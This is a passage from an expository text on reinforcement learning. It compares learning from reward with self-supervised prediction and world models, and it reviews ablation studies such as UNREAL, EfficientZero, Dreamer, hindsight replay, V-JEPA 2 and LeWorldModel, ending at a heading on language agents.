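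Silver and colleagues can fairly count evolution in favour of their hypothesis, because a process driven only by reproductive success produced eyes, memory and the ability to learn by prediction. But it took an enormous number of lives, which supports LeCun's complaint that reinforcement learning needs too many trials. Evolution also isn't reinforcement learning by an individual animal, since a mouse inherits its wiring and doesn't have to learn it through reward.

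### From brains to artificial agents

The salt experiment and the mouse study show that a brain can learn distinctions from experience without being rewarded for them, and can apply them once a reward makes them useful. LeCun recommends this order of training, although the mice followed it without a special objective designed by an engineer.

Some evidence also suggests that artificial networks trained by prediction develop features like those in a brain. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system that self-learns an ecologically-general representation*, a 2023 modelling study, compared many networks with recordings from mice. The closest match was a network trained with a contrastive objective, a form of self-supervised learning in which the network learns to give similar outputs for altered versions of one image and different outputs for different images. Networks that were better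 at labelling photographs didn't match the recordings more closely. But the study compared visual systems that had already developed, so it doesn't show how the mouse's features arose. Evolution could have built in some of the features that the network had to learn from images.

Animal experiments also can't cleanly measure how much reward contributes to learning. Researchers can withhold water, but they can't switch off curiosity, comfort or fear, any of which may act as a reward. They also can't remove what evolution has built into a mouse's brain. And a rewarded animal behaves differently from an unrewarded one, so it sees different things. To limit this difference, Zhong and colleagues had to fix the speed of their virtual corridors and ignore the moments when mice stopped to drink. With an artificial agent, an engineer can start two copies from the same random weights, give both the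 same recorded experience and remove the reward from one.

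## Agents trained on reward and prediction together

In an ablation, researchers train an agent once with a learning signal and once without it, then compare the scores to measure how much the agent depends on that signal. The comparison is usually flawed because each version of the agent collects its own experience. If the agent plays worse without the signal, it also sees less of the game, so its lower score reflects both the missing signal and the more limited experience.

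### One encoder, several losses

In most of these agents, a single encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, and several smaller networks, called heads, work from that list. The door robot might have one head that chooses the next movement, another that estimates value and a third that predicts the next image. Training reduces a combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

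where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ comes from reward, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. Each loss changes the weights of its own heads, but both change the encoder. If the encoder has to register where the handle is so that the robot can predict the next image, the head that chooses movements can use the handle's position too, even before the robot has earned any reward. Engineers usually discard the prediction head after training.

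Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An engineer can remove a loss, or keep it but stop its gradient before it reaches the encoder. If the engineer stops the gradient from reward prediction, the reward head still learns to predict reward, but only from features that the encoder learned through other losses.

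In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) trained agents on Atari games from reward alone, erased the heads that chose actions and estimated value, and trained the agents again. The agents recovered their skill far faster than they had first acquired it, so most of the original training time had gone into learning useful features in the encoder. The result also supports Silver's side, because the agents learned those features from reward.

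Shelhamer and colleagues then tried to get good features sooner. They recorded 100,000 steps of random play and trained an encoder on three tasks: finding which frame in a short sequence came from another moment, identifying the action taken between frames, and classifying the reward as positive, negative or zero. They then trained the pretrained agents with RL on six games. Over the first 10 million updates, these agents were on average 2.7 times as data-efficient as agents starting from random weights, measured by the area under the learning curve. The advantage was mostly temporary, as it was for the mice that had already seen the pictures. Over all 60 million updates, it fell to 1.3 times, and the pretrained agents' best scores were between 99% and 111% of the baseline's.

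In a direct comparison on Pong, Shelhamer and colleagues got better results by adding the auxiliary losses during RL than by pretraining. Inferring the agent's actions was useless as pretraining but helped as an auxiliary loss. A likely reason is that pretraining on random play covers only the situations a beginner gets into, while an auxiliary loss trains the encoder on whatever the agent is currently seeing.

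They also froze encoders trained from reward alone and tested how well new heads could do the self-supervised tasks with those features. On most tasks, accuracy was more than 30% lower than when they trained the whole network for the task. This fits Burfoot's argument about what a learner misses if it depends on reward alone.

### Auxiliary tasks that use reward

At about the same time, David Silver and others at DeepMind published a more successful agent, UNREAL, in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016). UNREAL added three auxiliary tasks to a standard RL agent. For pixel control, the agent divided the screen into 400 small cells and learned how to make the pixels in each cell change as much as possible. For reward prediction, it saw three frames and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Rewards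 were rare, so half the training examples were chosen to include one. The third task gave the agent extra practice at estimating value from recent experience.

The auxiliary tasks raised the mean score on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, from 54% to 87% of an expert human's, and the median from 45% to 92%. UNREAL, the agent trained with these tasks, needed about a tenth as many steps, on average, to match the best score of the agent trained without them.

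The paper's title calls the tasks unsupervised, but two of the three predict reward or value. Pixel control is harder to classify. The agent learns it with an RL algorithm, but the number it tries to increase measures what happened on the screen rather than success at the game. Pixel control resembles one of Horde's demons, but each demon had separate weights, while UNREAL's tasks share an encoder with the main policy. By the test proposed earlier, pixel control counts as self-supervised learning and the other two tasks count as learning from reward. Each task improved the agent when Jaderberg and colleagues added it, so both kinds of learning contributed.

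### Augmentation as a confound

CURL, introduced in April 2020, seemed to be a clearer success for self-supervised learning. It adds a contrastive loss to an RL agent, which trains the encoder to represent two random crops of the same image similarly. The agents learned in few steps, apparently because of the contrastive loss.

Within a month, two other methods, RAD and DrQ, made similar gains without any auxiliary loss. Both alter the input images, which researchers call augmentation. RAD crops or shifts each image at random and then runs ordinary RL on the result, while DrQ alters each image twice and averages the two value estimates. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists scores for 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. CURL has a mean of 38% of the human score and a median of 18%, compared with 36% and 27% for DrQ.

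Augmentation helps because moving the picture by a few pixels rarely changes which action is best, so each reward can train the network on many versions of the same scene. The engineer builds the knowledge that small shifts are irrelevant into the training, so the agent doesn't learn it from reward or prediction. CURL's agents used augmentation as well as the contrastive loss, so comparing them with agents trained on unaltered images couldn't show how much each contributed.

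Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, tested whether self-supervised losses help a standard RL agent that already trains on augmented images. They compared 19 ways of adding such a loss, with the same amount of experience. The losses included contrastive ones, reconstructing the image, predicting how far it had been rotated, and predicting actions, rewards or the next encoding. On six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, 11 of the 19 failed to improve on augmentation alone. With two of those, the agent did worse than one trained without augmentation. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for the best weighted mixture of losses. The best mixture only slightly outperformed RAD and didn't outperform DrQ, two methods that use augmentation without a self-supervised loss.

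The other settings gave different results. On seven Atari games, augmentation lowered the scores, and image reconstruction was the only self-supervised loss that clearly raised them. On a real robot arm that had to reach for an object, the agent learned nothing useful without augmentation, and augmentation alone beat both CURL and a mixture found by the search.

This is good evidence that much of CURL's apparent success came from augmentation, but weaker evidence against prediction in general. Most of the 19 losses concern a single image or a single step, and none of the agents used its predictions to plan. SPR, an agent that predicts its own encodings several steps ahead and also uses augmentation, scores well above DrQ in the results Ye and colleagues list, with a mean of 70% and a median of 42%. SPR and DrQ differ in other ways too, so a stronger test would compare the same agent with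 and without the prediction loss.

### Adding a prediction loss to MuZero

Ye and colleagues ran that test on MuZero, the DeepMind system that learns a world model and plans by searching through sequences of imagined actions. MuZero turns an image into an abstract state and predicts the state that would follow each action. But it trains this model only on rewards, value estimates and the actions its search recommends. Training never compares an imagined state with what the agent sees next, so the model only has to be accurate about what affects value, as the value equivalence principle allows.

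With enough experience, MuZero can learn to play Atari games at a superhuman level. Ye and colleagues' own version of MuZero, trained on two hours of play per game, reached a mean of only 56% of the human score. They argued that a single reward number and noisy value estimates provide too little information about the environment to train a model quickly.

EfficientZero adds a consistency loss. After each action, it encodes the next real image and moves the imagined state closer to that encoding, repeating this for five steps. As in LeCun's JEPA, the target is an abstract representation rather than an image, here a list of at least several hundred numbers. EfficientZero stops the gradient on the side of the real image, a standard safeguard against giving every image the same output.

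EfficientZero has two other additions. It predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the exact step at which each reward will arrive, and it recalculates old value targets with its current policy. Ye and colleagues removed each addition in turn. They used a scale on which random play scores 0 and a human after two hours of practice scores 1.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
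| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Without predicting total reward | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without recalculated value targets | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

Removing the consistency loss hurt performance the most, lowering the median score by 69%. The median is a safer measure than the mean here because the full agent scored 14 times the human level on Breakout, and that one game accounts for more than a quarter of its mean. Without the loss, scores fell in 21 of the 26 games, tied in one and showed a small or moderate improvement in four, although Ye and colleagues write that every game got much worse. Some of the declines were huge, such as the drop from 17,751 to 2,700 on Road Runner.

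They also checked for the confound that had misled readers of CURL. On eight games, they trained one version without augmentation and another without the consistency loss. On Breakout, the full agent scored 389, compared with 365 without augmentation and 12 without the consistency loss. The version without augmentation did worse than the full agent on some games and better on others, but it beat the version without the consistency loss on all eight.

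To see what the consistency loss had changed, Ye and colleagues froze the trained agents and taught a separate network to turn their abstract states back into images. The network could recover the present image whether or not an agent had been trained with the loss, but it could recover recognisable images from imagined states only if the agent had. MuZero's training signals alone had therefore preserved the present image but had not taught the model, in two hours of play, to predict what happens next.

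The experiment shows that prediction greatly reduces the experience an agent needs, but it doesn't rule out learning the same thing from reward alone. DQN, which learned from reward without a world model, reached a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 on these games with 500 times as much data. Silver and colleagues did not claim that learning from reward would be fast.

### Which loss shapes Dreamer's world model

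Dreamer relies on prediction more heavily than EfficientZero does. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; also published in *Nature* in 2025) describes its third version, DreamerV3. Its encoder compresses each image, and its world model predicts the next compressed state from the present one and the action. The agent also learns to use each state to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. It then learns its policy from sequences of up to 16 steps that the world model generates, with a value function to account for rewards further ahead.

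DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. In the video game Minecraft, it was the first agent to collect diamonds without human examples or a designed sequence of easier tasks. To get a diamond, a player has to obtain 12 items in order, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found one within 100 million steps.

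To find out which loss was responsible for its features, DreamerV3 was trained on 14 tasks in two versions, one in which reward and value prediction could not shape the world model's states and one in which image reconstruction could not. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the previous version of Dreamer, reports a similar test on 55 games. Stopping the image gradients lowered the score on 51 games, raised it on three and made no difference on one. Stopping the reward gradients lowered it on 22, raised it on 15 and made no difference on 18.

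The 15 improvements are as interesting as the 51 declines. The paper suggests that features independent of past rewards may work better in situations the agent hasn't met, an advantage Burfoot's rabbit also had.

But the agent still received reward in both tests. Even with its gradient stopped, the reward head learned to predict reward, and the policy learned to increase reward. These experiments show that Dreamer can learn nearly all its features from observations and use reward only to decide what to do with them. LeCun proposes using observations and reward in the same way.

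Dreamer and MuZero are both successful, although Dreamer learns its model mainly from observations and MuZero mainly from reward. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 beat MuZero on 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game for each system, using a fraction of the computing. This is evidence in favour of training on observations, but it is weaker than an ablation would be, because the two systems also have different networks and only MuZero searches before it acts.

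### When predicting everything hurts

Image reconstruction worked very well for Dreamer but made several other agents worse. In three Labyrinth mazes, Jaderberg and colleagues replaced pixel control with a loss for reconstructing the image. The agent learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than an agent trained on reward alone. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better than reconstruction, and learning to control those changes worked best. Jaderberg and colleagues retuned every version for every maze, so poor settings probably don't explain the result. In Shelhamer and colleagues' experiments, pretraining with one common form of reconstruction was mostly harmful, and it halved the final score on the game BeamRider.

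A pixel loss gives every pixel the same weight. Suppose the handle covers 50 pixels of the door robot's image and a television beside the door covers 2,500. Errors on the television can then add 50 times as much to the loss as errors on the handle. If the encoder can represent only part of the scene, training will favour the television programme over the handle. Jaderberg and colleagues suspected a similar problem in Labyrinth, where the walls and floors shimmer and pulse and the objects that bring reward are rarely in view.

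Irrelevant visual detail can greatly disturb an agent. In *Intrinsically Motivated Self-supervised Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simulated control tasks with plain surroundings, then tested them with natural video playing in the background. One agent, SODA, uses a self-supervised loss that compares altered versions of the same image. Its score fell from 840 to 331 for making a two-legged figure walk, and from 474 to 30 for swinging up a pendulum. When only the colours changed, its walking score fell less, to 645.

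These results show the weakness of training with a background that never moved, which gave the encoder little pressure to learn to ignore it. A pixel loss can't explain them, because SODA doesn't reconstruct pixels. Labyrinth is closer to a test of reconstruction itself, because its moving textures were present throughout training and the loss favoured reproducing them.

Dreamer's designers faced the same problem. Hafner and colleagues note that complex 3D scenes contain details an agent doesn't need, while in a game with a static background a single pixel may matter. Earlier versions of Dreamer needed different settings for these two cases. DreamerV3 has a small extra loss that makes its compressed states easier to predict, which discourages it from storing unpredictable flicker. The loss switches off once the mismatch between prediction and reality is below about 1.44 bits, so training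 can focus on the image and the reward. *DreamerPro* (2021) and *MuDreamer* (2024) remove image reconstruction from Dreamer.

### Touch without sight

An auxiliary loss can also help an agent that has no images to reconstruct. In *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, Miller, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot hand that received only its joint positions and velocities, its last action and signals from 17 binary touch sensors. Because the hand had no camera, image augmentation couldn't confound the results. They compared RL alone with RL plus one of four auxiliary losses, and tuned the settings separately for each combination of loss and task.

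In the hardest task, the hand had to rotate two balls around each other. The RL-only agents averaged 5 rotations in ten seconds, while agents that also predicted their own encodings several steps ahead averaged 17. The latter agents also kept more old experience for the auxiliary loss to reuse, so the gain isn't due to the loss alone. The best RL-only agent managed 13 rotations, which suggests that reward can teach the skill, but unreliably. When the task was to bounce a ball, the same kind of loss raised the average from 69 bounces to 79.

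The choice of what to predict mattered here too. On the rotation task, agents that reconstructed only the touch signals did much better than agents that also reconstructed the joint readings. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between the two targets, so a loss can make an agent learn irrelevant detail even when the data contain no pixels. They estimated that the encodings of the agents that predicted ahead contained nearly three times as much information about the balls' positions and movement as those of the RL-only agents. In the bouncing task, however, their estimate was highest for the RL-only agent, apparently because it kept repeating one motion. They didn't test the agents on a physical robot.

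### Dependence is not a share

The effects of an agent's components can overlap, so an ablation can't divide credit among them. If removing prediction lowers the score by 69%, it doesn't follow that prediction supplied 69% of what the agent knew. In EfficientZero, removing the consistency loss lowers the mean score by 1.062, removing the prediction of total reward lowers it by 0.461, and removing the recalculated targets lowers it by 0.468. These drops add up to 1.991, more than the full agent's score of 1.943, because the three additions depend on one another.

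The door robot is a more extreme case. Almost all the information in its weights came from images, but removing either reward or prediction could keep it from ever learning to open the door.

An ablation can also make a signal look less important than it was. If reward and prediction would each train the encoder to represent the handle, removing either one does little damage because the encoder can still learn from the other. This may be why stopping the reward gradients made no difference on 18 of Dreamer's games. Without reconstruction, those gradients might have produced good features themselves.

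Tuning also affects the size of the drop. Engineers usually choose an agent's settings while all its signals are present, and a version with one signal missing might need different settings to do its best. The separate searches by Miller and colleagues are therefore fairer than a test that removes a loss and changes nothing else.

A prediction loss can also affect where an agent goes. Zhao and colleagues added the self-supervised loss to the reward, so that the agent sought out images its encoder handled badly. On the pendulum task, where rewards are hard to find, this raised CURL's average score from 172 to 780, though scores varied enormously between runs of the original CURL. On the walking task, where rewards are frequent, it made almost no difference. Both versions used the same encoder and auxiliary loss. The pendulum agent improved because adding prediction errors to its reward led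 it to states where it could earn the task's own reward.

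## Agents trained first, or only, without reward

All the agents in the previous section received their task's reward while learning. A stricter test of LeCun's claim is to withhold that reward for most or all of training and see what the agent can still do. Researchers have mainly done this by treating whatever the agent reaches as a goal, by training a world model and planning with it, and by having the agent learn a wide range of behaviour before anyone chooses a task.

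An agent cannot prefer one action to another unless something ranks their results. Designers who remove the reward usually partly replace it with something else, such as a picture of the goal, a way to measure the distance to it, or recordings of people who already knew the task. It matters whether this substitute was used to train the agent's weights or only to choose actions after training.

### Turning failures into goals

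Hindsight Experience Replay, which Pieter Abbeel used to answer LeCun's cake comparison, is the simplest of these methods. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed it for tasks that reward only complete success. The policy receives a goal as well as the current state, so one network can pursue many goals. After an attempt, the algorithm stores every step with the original goal and the reward, which is −1 until the agent meets the goal. It then stores the steps again, but replaces the goal with something the agent reached in that attempt and recalculates the rewards.

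The relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes, but not the effects of those actions. It works only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy from actions taken under another.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried the method on a row of bits, each 0 or 1, which the agent flips one at a time to match a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, and a 40-step attempt visits at most 40 new ones, so an agent flipping bits at random would succeed about once in 27 billion attempts at best. DQN alone solved the problem only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved up to 50. The agent learned from its failures how flipping bits changes the row and could apply this to targets it had never reached, so it didn't have to reach a 50-bit target by luck first.

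They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target position, to hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of the arm's reach, and to lift a box. A standard RL algorithm solved none of these tasks from success-or-failure rewards. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly. For lifting, half the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper, though the team later found a way to train without this. They then ran the lifting policy on a real robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with small errors added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

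They also tried a reward at every step based on the change in the box's distance from the target. Such a reward can supply far more bits than a single success-or-failure signal, but it is useful only if it favours the behaviour that leads to success. The arm learned none of the tasks with it, even with relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, apparently because the reward penalised clumsy pushes in the wrong direction.

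According to Packt Hub's report of his NIPS 2017 talk, Abbeel accepted that reward alone gives an agent little signal. The extra rewards in hindsight replay come from the agent's own observations, but the designers also add information about what matters. Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote the test for success, which allowed an error of 7 centimetres for pushing and lifting and 20 for sliding. They also wrote the rule that turns an observed state into a goal. The rule keeps the object's position but drops the arm's, so the arm learned to move boxes rather than to reach particular poses. Together, the test and the rule are effectively a reward, though a general one that applies to every target position.

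### Learning which goals an action leads to

Contrastive RL trains its critic, the network that scores actions, without using any reward. The algorithm takes a state and action from a recorded attempt, together with a state that came later in the same attempt. It mixes this later state with states from other attempts, and the critic has to pick it out. For example $i$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}$$

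where $f$ is the critic's score, $g_i$ is the state that really came later and the sum runs over all the candidates. The loss is small when the true future state scores much higher than the others. A trained critic therefore gives high scores to goals that an action makes likely, and the policy learns to choose actions that score highly for the goal it has received.

Picking one of 512 equally likely candidates yields 9 bits, compared with at most one from a right-or-wrong reward. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, asked whether this loss could train much larger networks than RL normally uses. They respond to LeCun's 2016 argument by combining the two kinds of learning. Networks in comparable RL work have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on ten simulated tasks, and up to 1,024 on the hardest. These are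 some of their scores, counted as the number of steps out of 1,000 that the agent spent near the goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object, easy version | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged "ant", hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Adding layers changed the agents' behaviour as well as their scores. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, with 16 it walked there, and with 256 it learned to vault the wall of the U-shaped maze. Performance on that maze kept rising up to 1,024 layers, but only the critic was that deep. The policy network stayed at 512 layers because training became unstable when it was deeper.

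Ordinary RL algorithms that learned from a reward of 1 near the goal gained nothing from more than four layers, even with hindsight relabelling, so the contrastive loss seems to matter, not just the relabelled goals. But SAC, one of the reward-based algorithms, learned faster at first on two of the humanoid mazes, and the deep contrastive agents caught up with it but did not overtake it.

Depth also failed to help when agents had to learn from a fixed set of recordings. As the network grew from 4 to 64 layers, performance fell sharply on two of three such tasks and rose slightly on the third. Another experiment may help explain this result. Wang and colleagues let one network collect all the experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow, because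 its experience covered too little of the environment. In these experiments, an agent that could pursue goals well also collected better data.

The critic learns by self-supervision under the test proposed earlier, because its targets record what happened and not whether it was good. But the mathematics still includes a reward, which Wang and colleagues define as the probability of reaching the goal at the next step, and the critic in effect learns the value function for that reward. The designers also choose which goals to set during training and which features of the state a goal specifies. If a goal specifies only a location, walking there and being flung there count equally as success.

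### Planning towards a picture

A world model lets an agent work out its actions after training, so its designers don't need to train a policy. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta did this on real robots, using LeCun's joint-embedding approach. They first trained an encoder to predict the encodings of missing parts of videos. Most of the video came from a YouTube collection of about 1.4 million hours, and another 134,000 hours came from tutorials.

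These videos contain no robot commands, so a model can't learn from them what a robot's own movements do. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This network predicts the encoding of the next frame from the encoding of the present frame, the gripper's position and its next movement. The clips included successes and failures, and the researchers discarded all information about which clips were successful and what task the arm was doing.

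To use the model, a person supplies a picture of the result they want. The robot then chooses its movements $a_1, \dots, a_T$ to minimise

$$\lVert P(a_1, \dots, a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $z$ is the encoding of what the camera sees now, $s$ is the state of the gripper, $P$ is the encoding the model predicts after the movements, and $z_g$ is the encoding of the goal picture. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The planner samples many sequences at random, keeps those predicted to end closest to the goal, samples new ones like them and repeats. As in LeCun's design, the robot carries out only the first movement before it plans again.

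Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data. Meta reported in its June 2025 announcement of V-JEPA 2 that robots succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. For these tasks, people supplied a series of pictures showing intermediate stages, such as the object in the gripper. Like the small rewards that the designer of Burfoot's coffee robot added, these pictures divide the task into stages for the robot, so the success rate doesn't measure how well it could find the stages itself.

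*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as planning "without any task-specific training or reward". That is accurate for the training, since no measure of task success changed the model's weights. But the robot still ranks its options by their distance to the goal picture, just as LeCun's proposed agent ranks its options with the discomfort module. The robot has a reward in the sense of a goal, but it didn't learn how arms and cups behave from it. The proportions of the training data also fit the cake analogy, with over a million hours of watching and about 62 hours of acting.

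The training data also reflected some human purposes. The team filtered the YouTube collection to favour scenes like those in four datasets of human activity, such as cooking. This filtering raised a smaller encoder's average score on video-understanding tests by 1.4 points. In the 62 hours of robot recordings, people steered the arm by remote control. An arm moving at random for that long would rarely have picked anything up, so the model would have had few examples from which to learn to predict the effects of grasping.

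A much smaller system shows what planning of this kind can do without a million hours of video. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a team that includes LeCun, trained an encoder and a predictor together from recordings of the task environment. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The training loss has two terms. The first is the error in predicting the next encoding. The second pushes the distribution of encodings towards a bell curve in every direction, as in LeJEPA. The whole system has about 15 million weights, and one graphics processor can train it in a few hours.

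On a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel had an 18% higher success rate than PLDM, an earlier system that needed seven loss terms. It also beat DINO-WM, whose encoder had been pretrained on about 124 million images, and planned up to 48 times as fast. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions with a robot arm. Both earlier systems did better than LeWorldModel on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that such a simple environment has too little variety to match the many-dimensional bell curve that the loss requires.

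LeWorldModel also learned some physics. A linear formula could recover the block's position from the encodings with a correlation of 0.99, and its angle with 0.90. When an object suddenly jumped to another place, the prediction error rose sharply. When it suddenly changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant, even though the model had not been rewarded for treating position as more important than colour.

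### Near goals and distant ones

Maes and colleagues report that planning still works only over short horizons, because each predicted step adds error to the next. In *LeMario*, Benjamin Bai (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel, trained it on Super Mario Bros., and found that this limit can be restrictive. He used 737,134 frames from 280 episodes across 32 levels. He tested the model on episodes it hadn't seen, because consecutive frames are so similar that even a forecast of no change scores well. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines, and it used the button presses in its predictions.

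It could also plan towards nearby goals. Given a picture of Mario a short way ahead, the planner moved him to within two pixels of one target and five pixels of another. But when Bai set the goal further into the level, Mario couldn't reliably jump over the first major obstacle. Bai concluded that the model had learned to predict the game but not how to make progress through it.

This is one person's project with one game, so the failure may partly reflect choices that a larger team would have made differently. But it also has two likely causes that aren't specific to Mario. Five steps cover only 25 frames, less than half a second of play, so accurate predictions over five steps don't show that the model can predict a whole jump and what follows. The difference between two encodings can also be a poor measure of how far apart two situations are in the game. A picture of Mario stuck against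 a pipe may resemble the goal more than a picture of him backing up for a run, even though backing up is how he gets past the pipe.

Wang and colleagues saw the same problem in a maze where the ant has to start by moving away from its goal. A 4-layer critic gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while a 64-layer critic gave high scores along the route through the maze. Both learned from the order of events, without a reward, but only the deeper one learned how the places were connected. In a related test, the agents trained only on goals at most 3 units away. The 4-layer agents then reached only the easiest of the more distant goals, while the 64-layer agents sometimes reached the hardest by combining short stretches they had practised.

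World-model planners can learn a better distance measure in a similar way. *Temporal-Distance JEPA* keeps LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor, but learns a planning cost from the order of steps in reward-free recordings. It uses the number of steps between states in the same recording, and treats pairs from different recordings as rough examples of states that are far apart.

A distance in steps is a value function with its sign flipped. If the agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, as in hindsight replay, then a state $k$ steps from the goal has a value of $-k$, so minimising the number of steps maximises that reward. LeMario's planner lacked a value function, an estimate of how good a state is beyond the point where its predictions end. An agent can get such an estimate from observations alone, so the failure isn't evidence that it needs a reward from outside. But the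 planner needed more than accurate prediction, as Silver and colleagues argued, and RL researchers have studied the missing part for decades.

Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) note in *FF-JEPA* that a picture of the goal isn't always available for a real task, and that existing planners are too slow and ineffective over long horizons. They propose a planner with more than one level. Even when a goal picture is available, it specifies more than the task requires. A photograph of the room with its door open also shows where the chair was, so a robot that compares whole images may try to put the chair back. A reward for an open door contains far less information than the photograph, but it doesn't depend on where the chair is.

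### Preparing for a reward that comes later

A third approach is to train the agent before anyone specifies a goal and give it an ordinary reward afterwards. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues tested early versions of this approach in 2021 with the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which has 12 tasks for a simulated walker, four-legged robot and robot arm. Agents first trained for up to 2 million steps without the task's reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn the task with it. Most of the eight methods the team compared gave the agent a reward of its own, such as one for reaching states it predicted badly or had rarely visited.

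Pretraining helped, but none of the eight methods solved the whole benchmark, and longer pretraining often brought no further improvement. This early result counts against the idea that an agent only needs to explore for long enough. The theorems on reward-free exploration guarantee success in small worlds where the agent can try everything, but a walking robot has far too many possible movements to try them all, and most of them make it fall.

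Also in 2021, Touati and Ollivier's *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* proposed a way to prepare an agent for many rewards at once. The method builds on the successor representation, the model of what rats learn by wandering in a maze. That representation describes a single policy, or way of behaving, but a new reward may require a different one.

Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward representation covers a whole family of policies. Each policy $\pi_z$ has a label $z$, which is a list of perhaps a hundred numbers. Two networks, $F$ and $B$, produce lists of the same length, and their product approximates the expected future visits to each state:

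$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$$

Here $M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')$ counts the visits to $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi_z$ from then on, with later visits given less weight. The agent can learn $M^{\pi_z}$ by temporal-difference updates, with visits in place of rewards. At the same time, it trains $\pi_z$ to take the action for which $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ is largest.

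When a reward $R$ arrives, the agent summarises it as

$$z_R = \sum_{s'} B(s')\,R(s')$$

The value of an action is the sum over states of future visits times reward, so it equals $F(s,a,z_R)^\top z_R$ for the policy labelled $z_R$. That policy already takes the action with the highest value. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own value function can't be improved, so it is optimal for the new reward. The agent finds it with one sum, without further training or planning. If the door robot has seen a thousand states and its owner marks those where the door is open, the robot can select the right behaviour by adding up $B$ over the marked states.

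Touati and Ollivier proved that this method gives the best policy for every reward if the networks are perfect, and that otherwise it falls short of the best policy by an amount proportional to their error. They tested it on mazes, the game Ms. Pac-Man and a simulated robot arm, where it compared well with algorithms trained to reach goals.

The label's length limits which rewards the agent can distinguish. In a world of 1,000 states, a reward function consists of 1,000 numbers, but the label $z_R$ may hold only a hundred. Some different rewards will then share a label, and the agent will behave the same way for all of them. Where the agent explored and which labels it practised during training determine which differences between rewards the labels preserve. The method's designers therefore still make assumptions about future rewards when they choose the training data.

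Those assumptions are easy to see in Meta Motivo, which Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues introduced in 2025 to control a simulated human body. It uses forward-backward representations and learns from recordings of human movement. The agent gets no task reward during training, but a second network learns to tell the recordings from the agent's own movements, and the agent is rewarded for movements that could pass as human. Without this reward, most of the policies it learned might have made the body thrash about on the ground. After training, one model can imitate a motion, reach a pose or follow a newly written reward without further learning. Its designers report that it performs competitively with methods trained for each task and better than earlier unsupervised methods.

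Dreamer 4 uses a more familiar reward, but only after it has learned its world model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap described it in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). DreamerV3 learned its model and policy together while playing Minecraft, whereas Dreamer 4 learns from about 2,500 hours of recorded play and never interacts with the game during training. It first learns to predict the video. Next it learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict from the recordings when a task has been completed. It practises inside its own world model only in the last stage, where RL improves the policy using the predicted rewards.

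Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, although it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. Reward came only after the world model had learned how the game works, but the RL stage still improved the agent beyond imitation alone. The recordings came from people who could already play. They chopped wood, made tools and dug mines, so the world model was trained on situations that an untrained agent would almost never reach. DreamerV3, which had no human recordings, needed the game's rewards to reach them.

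### Language agents that watch what their actions do

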